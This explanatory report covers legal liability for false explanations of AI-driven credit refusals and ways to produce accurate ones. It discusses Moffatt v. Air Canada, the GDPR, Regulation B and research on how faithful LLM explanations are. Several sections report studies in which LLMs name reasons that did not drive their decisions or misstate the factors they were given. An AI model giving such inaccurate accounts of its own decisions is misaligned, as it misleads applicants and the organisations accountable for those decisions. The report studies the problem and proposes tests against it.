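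The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* records that the Commission concluded governments were unlikely to agree and officially withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Claims based on fault therefore still depend mainly on national law. The MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this leaves, and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies involved in an AI system, in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of Parliament are split over whether to bring the rules back.

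### Air Canada's chatbot

Courts in common law countries can award compensation for purely financial loss when someone relies on a careless false statement. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied this rule to a chatbot's statement in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought two flights, but the airline refused a refund because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

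To win, Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- That reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fare Moffatt had paid and the reduced fare, plus interest and fees.

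The same reasoning would help an applicant whose bank blamed a false explanation on its LLM. It could also help someone who received a mistranslated letter with the correct original attached. If a company sends a Dutch translation because the customer doesn't read French, it can hardly expect the customer to find the mistake by checking the French original.

But *Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada did not disclose what kind of chatbot it used. The chatbot also misstated a general policy, so Moffatt could prove the error with a screenshot and a web page. An applicant who claims that a letter gives the wrong reason for a decision has no such page to compare it with.

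A lender might also try to avoid liability with a disclaimer. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), the leading English case on careless statements, a bank gave a misleading credit reference but escaped liability because it had supplied the reference "without responsibility". A similar disclaimer in a refusal letter might defeat a negligence claim in some common law courts, but it would not release the lender from a statutory duty to give accurate reasons.

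### Claims in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets applicants sue a lender that breaks its rules, including the notice requirements in Regulation B. They can recover actual losses and, in an individual case against a private lender, up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, the limit on punitive damages is $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. The lender must also pay the legal costs of an applicant who wins. In federal court, applicants must show concrete harm, so a letter with a false explanation that changed nothing for them may not be enough.

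Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice if the lender corrects it as soon as possible after discovering it. The error must be mechanical, electronic or clerical, and the lender must show that it had procedures reasonably designed to avoid such errors. The official commentary gives a computer malfunction as an example.

A lender might argue that an LLM's false reason was a malfunction of this kind. That argument would be difficult to make if the lender had never tested the model's explanations, because LLMs are known to give false reasons. A lender that regularly compared the explanations with the factors behind its decisions would have a better defence if one letter still gave a false reason.

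Federal rules against deceptive practices provide another basis for enforcement. Under the Federal Trade Commission's test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does. Intent to deceive isn't required. A false reason for refusing credit could meet this test, since someone who believes their income is too low is less likely to check their payment records.

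The Commission has no power over banks, but other regulators apply similar rules to them. Individuals can't sue under these federal rules, although many state consumer laws allow private claims.

### Who pays: the bank, the model supplier or the translator?

Under the GDPR, the applicant can claim compensation from the bank, because the bank is the controller. A supplier that runs the model on the bank's behalf is a "processor", and is liable to the applicant only if it breached its own duties as a processor or acted outside the bank's instructions. If the model gives a false reason in response to an ordinary request, the supplier has not obviously done either. The same applies to a translation company that makes an honest mistake.

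The AI Act also places the duty to explain on the deployer, but a bank may be a provider as well. Under Article 25, a company that takes a general-purpose system and uses it for a high-risk purpose, such as assessing creditworthiness, becomes the provider of the resulting system. The original supplier must then give it the necessary information and technical help, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out such use. The AI Omnibus made suppliers liable to fines if they fail to give this help. These provisions apply to credit systems from December 2027.

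National tort law may offer a more direct claim against the supplier. *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* (De Rey, 2025) describes how Belgium replaced its tort rules with a new Book 6 of its Civil Code. According to Clifford Chance's *Caught in the Crossfire of "Book 6"* (2024), people can now bring tort claims against the companies they have contracts with, and against those companies' agents, for wrongful acts committed since 1 January 2025.

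This mainly helps existing customers, because an applicant without a contract could already bring a tort claim against the translator. If the bank wrongly explained why it had cut a cardholder's credit limit, the cardholder might be able to sue the translator as well as the bank. Either claimant would have to prove that the translator itself was at fault.

Contracts can decide who ultimately bears the cost. A bank could require its model supplier to reimburse the compensation it pays for false explanations, or a translation company to pay for translation errors. But suppliers often limit their liability, and if the contract doesn't promise faithful explanations, the bank will struggle to show that the supplier broke it. Whether a company can make a supplier reimburse a regulator's fine depends on national law.

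Some companies also try to pass losses on to customers. JPMorgan makes clients bear losses caused by its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). A bank can't use such a term to avoid its duty to explain under the GDPR. Under the new product liability directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability towards an injured person. It can agree not to recover compensation from a small company whose software it uses, but this doesn't affect the injured person's claim.

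### Proving that the reason was false

A qualified translator can prove a mistranslation fairly easily by comparing the two texts, but a false reason is much harder to prove because the evidence is in the bank's system.

A civil claim usually requires proof that the particular letter was probably false. General research on LLMs, such as Mayne and colleagues' measurement of the average rate of misleading explanations, doesn't prove that. It is more useful for showing that a careful bank would have tested its letters.

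The applicant can start by asking for their data, which would show the missed payments. This would give them a reason to doubt the letter but would not prove that the payments decided the case.

The strongest evidence would be a rerun by an independent expert. Suppose the model's decisions vary, and the expert runs each version of the file 20 times:

| File | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
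| Higher income | 18 |
| No missed payments | 2 |

The difference between 19 and 18 could easily be chance, but the fall from 19 to 2 is too large for that. The expert could therefore tell the court that the missed payments mattered far more than income.

To run this test, the expert needs the exact file the model received, the bank's instructions, and the same model version and settings. The court should also ask for any written reasoning, every draft of the letter, and the notes of any credit officer who took part. The drafts could show whether staff picked the explanation that suited the bank best.

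Belgian courts can order a party to produce documents and can appoint an expert. In exceptional cases, they can shift the burden of proof if applying the normal rule would be clearly unreasonable. A court might consider shifting it if the bank had deleted its records or could no longer run the model.

In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A court could draw a similar conclusion against a bank that refused to allow a rerun of the model, but should be more cautious if the supplier had withdrawn the model before anyone complained.

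The GDPR also helps the applicant with proof. Because controllers must be able to demonstrate compliance, the Court of Justice held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21, 2023) that a controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. By analogy, a bank should have to prove that its explanation was accurate. The applicant would still have to prove the damage and that the false explanation caused it.

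The new product liability directive has the most detailed disclosure rules. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may only have to show that one was likely. But the directive does not cover claims for purely financial loss.

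### What the Brussels applicant could claim

The applicant should first use the GDPR to ask the bank for an explanation of the decision. If the bank again gives low income as the reason, it clearly breaches Article 15, and the applicant can complain to the Belgian data protection authority, sue for compensation, or both.

If the bank still sends the explanation about income after its own reruns, it can no longer blame an unnoticed error by the model, and a regulator can take the intentional breach into account when setting the fine. The results of those reruns would also be the applicant's best evidence, although the applicant may not know they exist.

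How much the applicant can recover depends mainly on whether the payment records were correct. If they were wrong, and the applicant can show that the bank would have granted the loan once it had corrected them, the applicant can recover the €250 in extra interest. If that is uncertain, Belgian law allows compensation for the lost chance, which would be €150 for a 60% chance. If the records were right, the applicant may have only a small claim for distress and wasted expenses.

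These sums would rarely justify the cost of an expert and a lawyer, so a free complaint to the regulator is more realistic. Customers who received false letters could share the cost of a court case, but each would have to show what their own letter got wrong and what they lost as a result.

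## How can an organisation produce an explanation that is true and usable?

The Brussels bank could avoid most of these claims by sending a better first letter. The letter needs to give a true reason, but that may not be enough. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V shows that someone can act on a correct explanation and still be refused again.

The experiment, from November 2026, tested narrated explanations. Each decision came from written rules and an LLM only explained it, so the results don't show how well LLMs explain their own decisions. They also don't show how well LLMs would explain a rule in Dutch, because all the rules and prompts were in English.

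### When one true reason is not enough

In the earlier public housing case, an LLM cited a family's assets as the reason for refusal but didn't mention the family's home, which also barred admission. The explanation was true but lacked recourse validity, because changing the assets alone would not have reversed the decision. Changing the request itself doesn't count as recourse, so advising a student to apply for a different grant doesn't give an explanation recourse validity.

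Here, a reason is a set of facts that is enough for a refusal whatever else is in the file, and that would not be enough if any fact were removed. An explanation has recourse validity if and only if it cites at least one fact from every reason, not counting facts that define the request. The housing case has two reasons, {assets} and {home}, and the explanation covers only the first, so it lacks recourse validity.

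Giving one true reason can be enough if all the reasons share a fact. In a set of access rules modelled on the code-sharing site GitHub, every reason for a refusal involved the user's role. Changing the role could remove them all, so any one reason was enough to identify a change that would work.

### What the experiment found

Arunkumar V studied refusals under seven rule systems. Three decide who qualifies for US food assistance, public housing or student aid, and four control access to computer systems. A program worked out every reason for each of 420 refusals, and 20 LLMs wrote 141,750 explanations. In six of the seven systems, when a refusal had several reasons, naming just one almost never gave the person recourse, meaning a way to change the outcome.

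The table shows how often explanations had recourse validity. The small models are 11 open models with 8 to 21 billion parameters, and the frontier models are five from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Reasons for the refusal | Small models, ordinary prompt | Small models, told to name every rule | Frontier models, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| Three | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| Four or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

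Each frontier model succeeded on 92% to 99% of all refusals with several reasons. When a refusal had four or more reasons, even these models failed about one time in six on average.

When a refusal had several reasons, checking whether the explanation named a real one hardly helped to find explanations without recourse validity. Given one explanation with recourse validity and one without, the check scored the first higher 49% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. When a refusal had a single reason, the figure was 93% for the small models, because the true reason is then all the person needs.

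LLM judges had the same blind spot when asked whether the reasons were correct. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, the strongest judge ranked the pair correctly 97% of the time, but the weakest did so only 67% of the time. An agency that can run its own rules doesn't need an LLM judge, because it can change the cited facts and see whether the decision changes.

The best remedy was to compute the reasons and give them all to the model. Three of the small models averaged about 31% with the ordinary prompt and reached 95% when given every reason.

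Recourse validity still overstates how useful an explanation is, because an explanation passes if any change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision, even a change it never mentions. When the same three models had to say exactly what should change, following their advice reversed the decision only 17% to 21% of the time, although 25% to 34% of the same explanations passed the recourse validity test. A letter that tells the family to reduce its assets should therefore also state the limit.

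For some refusals, no change within the applicant's control would help. Among possible refusals with several reasons, the share of such cases ranged from 45% for food assistance to 86% for public housing. These figures count combinations of facts, not real applicants. An honest letter about such a refusal would say that reapplying won't help unless the records are wrong.

### Four ways to produce the reasons

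An organisation can use the model's own explanation of its decision, compute the reasons and use an LLM to put them into words, make the decision with a model that people can read directly, or have a person make the decision and write the reasons.

| Design | What it can guarantee | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided self-explanation | A readable text | That the reasons are true or complete |
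| Reasons computed from the decision rule, worded by an LLM | A correct record to check the letter against | That the LLM words the record correctly, or that the method picks the most useful reason |
| Inherently interpretable model, such as a scorecard | That the bank can trace exactly how each fact counted | That the rule is fair, or that changing one fact is enough |
| Human who decides, writes and signs | That a named person answers for the reasons | That this person noticed every influence, or judged independently of the model |

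### The unaided self-explanation

Self-explanations carry useful information about a model's behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues found, but they often leave out facts that mattered more than the ones they cite. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the US bank BNY asked eight models to match invented clients with financial advisers and to name the three client facts that had influenced them most. The researchers then changed the 18 facts in a client's profile one at a time and ran each new version three times.

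In 58% of the responses, changing some fact the model hadn't named altered its choice more often than changing the weakest of the three it had named. On average, changing the strongest unnamed fact altered the choice in 70% of runs, compared with 73% for the fact the model had ranked first. A lender that printed the model's three reasons would often leave out a fact that affected the decision more than one of those reasons did.

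Asking the model what would have changed its decision doesn't solve the problem. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this on datasets small enough to run every possible case. When models weren't told to keep the changes small, they proposed ones that nearly always altered the decision but were far larger than necessary. For example, when the model o3 had to change a house's details so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest and best-equipped house allowed.

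When the models had to propose the smallest change that would work, their proposals often failed. In a task about people's incomes, the average success rate dropped from 97% to 36%. A lender might therefore tell a loan applicant that they must double their income when a small rise would be enough, or suggest a rise that is too small.

### Computed reasons, worded by an LLM

If a decision comes from a scorecard or a set of rules, software can compute the reasons and an LLM can put them into plain language. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend using LLMs this way, with constrained prompts, a fixed output structure and a step that verifies the text.

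The verification matters because an LLM can turn a correct record into a false letter. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five LLMs on 100 refused German loan applications. For each application, the LLMs received the three most influential facts and their SHAP values, which show which way each fact pushed the decision. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction correctly 98% of the time, GPT-4.1 93%, and GPT-4o mini only 61%.

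Most of the errors were what the researchers call plausible falsehoods. Perhaps surprisingly, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour in this data, and GPT-4o mini always got this wrong. In another dataset, all three facts sometimes favoured a student whom the system had marked as likely to fail. In those cases, two models presented favourable facts as risks, and wrote that students who had never failed a class had "faced challenges in the past".

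Such errors can affect some groups more than others. Among employees refused a promotion, GPT-4o mini correctly identified whether the most important fact helped or hurt their case for 37% of women and 70% of men. It misread one to five years of work experience as a weakness, and more women than men had that much experience. Hiding the employees' sex would not fix this error, because it follows from their work history. The two most accurate models showed no such gaps, so choosing a better model helps, but an organisation should still compare error rates between groups.

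The computed record can itself point to the wrong fact. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example in which four facts raise an applicant's risk score:

- A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points, but only when they occur together.
- Late payments add 3 points.
- Recent credit enquiries add 2.5 points.

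A method based on Shapley values, the idea behind SHAP, gives 2 of the 4 points to each of the first two facts. A letter with room for two reasons would then name late payments and enquiries. But correcting the figure for credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either fact in the letter. The applicant would have no reason to check that figure, even if it was wrong. The lender should therefore also test the effect of changing each fact by itself.

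*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that when a method groups facts together, it may correctly identify a group called "revolving credit" as the problem without showing whether the cause is a high balance, a low limit or heavy use. The letter has to name one of these, so the lender needs a further test within the group.

Benefit agencies can also check a letter against the law automatically. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025) used an LLM to turn California's food assistance rules into formal logic. A program then tests whether the reason in a letter is compatible with those rules and, if it isn't, identifies the provision it conflicts with. This catches a letter that applies the wrong income limit, but would probably miss the housing letter, because the family's assets do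 bar admission.

### When the LLM is the decision rule

The Brussels bank can't compute its reasons this way, because its LLM makes the decision. Arunkumar V could run all 2,304 combinations of facts in the public housing rules, but a loan file with 21 items and some free text has too many possible versions to run them all. The bank also can't rely on the lending policy in the prompt to explain the decision, because the model may not follow it. The bank can still rerun the model on changed files and have an LLM describe the results, but those results cover only the changes it tried.

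The bank could instead use the LLM only to extract facts, such as the number of missed payments on a bank statement, and make the decision with a written rule. Staff could check the extracted facts against the documents, and software could compute the reasons from the rule. The bank would lose whatever benefit it gets from having the LLM assess the file as a whole.

### A scorecard or a person

A scorecard has no hidden reasons, but a letter based on one can still be unhelpful. The applicant in the earlier scorecard example had 105 points when the pass mark was 150. Compared with people who had just passed, the applicant's largest shortfall was in payment history. Raising it to that group's average would add 25 points, bringing the total to 130, so the lender would refuse again. A useful letter would say that improving payment history alone was unlikely to be enough, and would also name the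 next largest shortfall.

An officer who makes a decision can answer questions about it and take responsibility for it. But if the officer has already read the model's recommendation, the reasons they sign may just restate the model's. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite research in which people often found models' self-explanations persuasive even when the model was wrong, and warn that this can lead people to rely too heavily on automated advice.

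They suggest having the model give only arguments for and against, with no recommendation. The bank could also have the officer record a provisional decision and the reasons for it before reading the model's text. Officers can misjudge their own motives too, so the bank should compare their stated reasons with their decisions on similar files.

### What to check before sending the letter

If the bank keeps its LLM, it should make four checks.

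The bank should run the original file several times, each in a fresh session so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. It should then change each cited fact on its own, and then all of them together. If the model still rejects the application after the combined change, the letter probably omits another reason. As in the housing case, testing facts one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

The bank should also test facts it didn't plan to cite, including those it would not want to have influenced the decision, such as the applicant's surname or postcode. The new values should be realistic, because the size of a change affects the result. In a second task, Pawar and colleagues had models rate risky prompts. Swapping the passage a model ranked first for one from a contrasting risk category changed the rating in 71% of runs, while swapping it for a similar passage changed the rating in 31%.

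If the bank runs some files in Dutch and others in French or English, it needs to repeat the test in each language, because faithfulness can differ between languages. If it always decides from an English file, it should at least replace any translated statement with the applicant's original words and run the file again.

A qualified translator should check the sentences that state the reason, the figures, the deadlines and the ways to challenge the decision. The translator should also see the test results. A second person could then read only the Dutch letter, list the suggested changes and apply them to the file. If the model's decision is still a refusal, the letter's advice doesn't work.

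The bank should keep the material a court's expert would need, the name of whoever reviewed the translation, and every test result, including any that contradicted the letter. Without these records, it can't show later that it tested the reason before sending the letter.

### A corrected letter for the Brussels applicant

Suppose the bank first changes each of the 21 items in the file, three runs at a time, and only the missed payments make a clear difference. It then runs seven versions of the application 20 times each:

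| Version of the application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted, with three missed payments | 19 |
| Higher income | 18 |
| Two missed payments | 18 |
| One missed payment | 9 |
| No missed payments | 2 |
| Applicant's note in the original Dutch | 19 |
| Three missed payments, but a loan of €3,000 | 3 |

The missed payments affected the result, but the translation of the applicant's note made no difference. Correcting one wrong entry would probably not be enough to change the result. With one missed payment left, approval and refusal are about equally likely, so a credit officer should decide such a case instead of the model.

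The smaller loan would not count as recourse in Arunkumar V's sense because it changes what the applicant asked for, but the letter can still offer it.

In English, the Dutch letter could say:

> We have refused your application for a loan of €5,000. An automated system made this decision, using your income, your existing debts and your payment history. The main reason is that our records show three missed payments, on the dates listed below. When we tested your application without them, the system approved it in 18 of 20 tests. With two missed payments, it still refused almost every time. A higher income alone made almost no difference. Please check the three dates. If any entry is wrong, tell us and we will correct it and assess your application again. If only some entries are wrong, a member of staff will make the new decision. If the entries are right, you could apply for a smaller loan.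 The system approved €3,000 in 17 of 20 tests, but we cannot promise the same result. You can also give us your view, contest this decision, or ask a member of staff to review it.

The letter should also give a contact person and explain how to complain to the data protection authority. It should list every kind of personal data the system used, so the bank would have to add anything else the file contained, such as the applicant's postcode.

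### Is this too expensive?

The first round of tests takes 63 runs (21 items, three runs each) and the second takes 140, for a total of 203. If each run costs one cent, testing this letter costs about €2. Testing every letter would cost a lender that sends 10,000 refusals a year about €20,000 annually, plus staff time. Computing exact reasons for a conventional model can also take many runs. In the paper on gradient-boosted credit models, the calculation took 64 runs for each comparison applicant, even with the facts combined into only six groups.

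Three runs per item are enough to find a decisive fact but not a weak one. If changing a fact reverses the decision in 90% of runs, the chance that three runs all miss it is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If it does so in only 20% of runs, the chance is 0.8³, or about 51%. The bank can therefore use a first round of three runs to find the main reason, but it shouldn't claim from that round that nothing else mattered.

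The bank can save money on the letters too. Under the GDPR, it owes an explanation only to people who ask, so it could run the full set of tests only for them and leave unverified reasons out of its first letters. This wouldn't work for a lender that must give reasons with every refusal. For translations, a qualified person could approve standard Dutch sentences once, with gaps for dates and figures, and then check only what staff put in the gaps and anything unusual. If even this costs too much, a scorecard is probably a better choice than an LLM for small loans.

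### Will applicants game the system?

A bank should want much of the behaviour it might call gaming, even though it may worry that accurate reasons teach people how to get around its rules. For example, someone who pays on time for a year because of the letter has become a better risk, and someone who has a false entry removed has corrected the bank's mistake.

Applicants may lie, especially about facts they report themselves. The bank can guard against this by checking payslips and payment records. If applicants can get approved by changing something unrelated to repayment, such as the time of day they apply, the bank should ask why its model uses that fact.

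Disclosing reasons is more dangerous where secrecy is part of the protection. Arunkumar V notes that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help an attacker probe it, but thinks disclosure is better on balance for benefits decisions, where an incomplete letter wastes people's time and money. A lender that suspects fraud may have good grounds to withhold how it detected the signs. It would need a legal basis for withholding this, and it still couldn't give a false reason instead of the real one.
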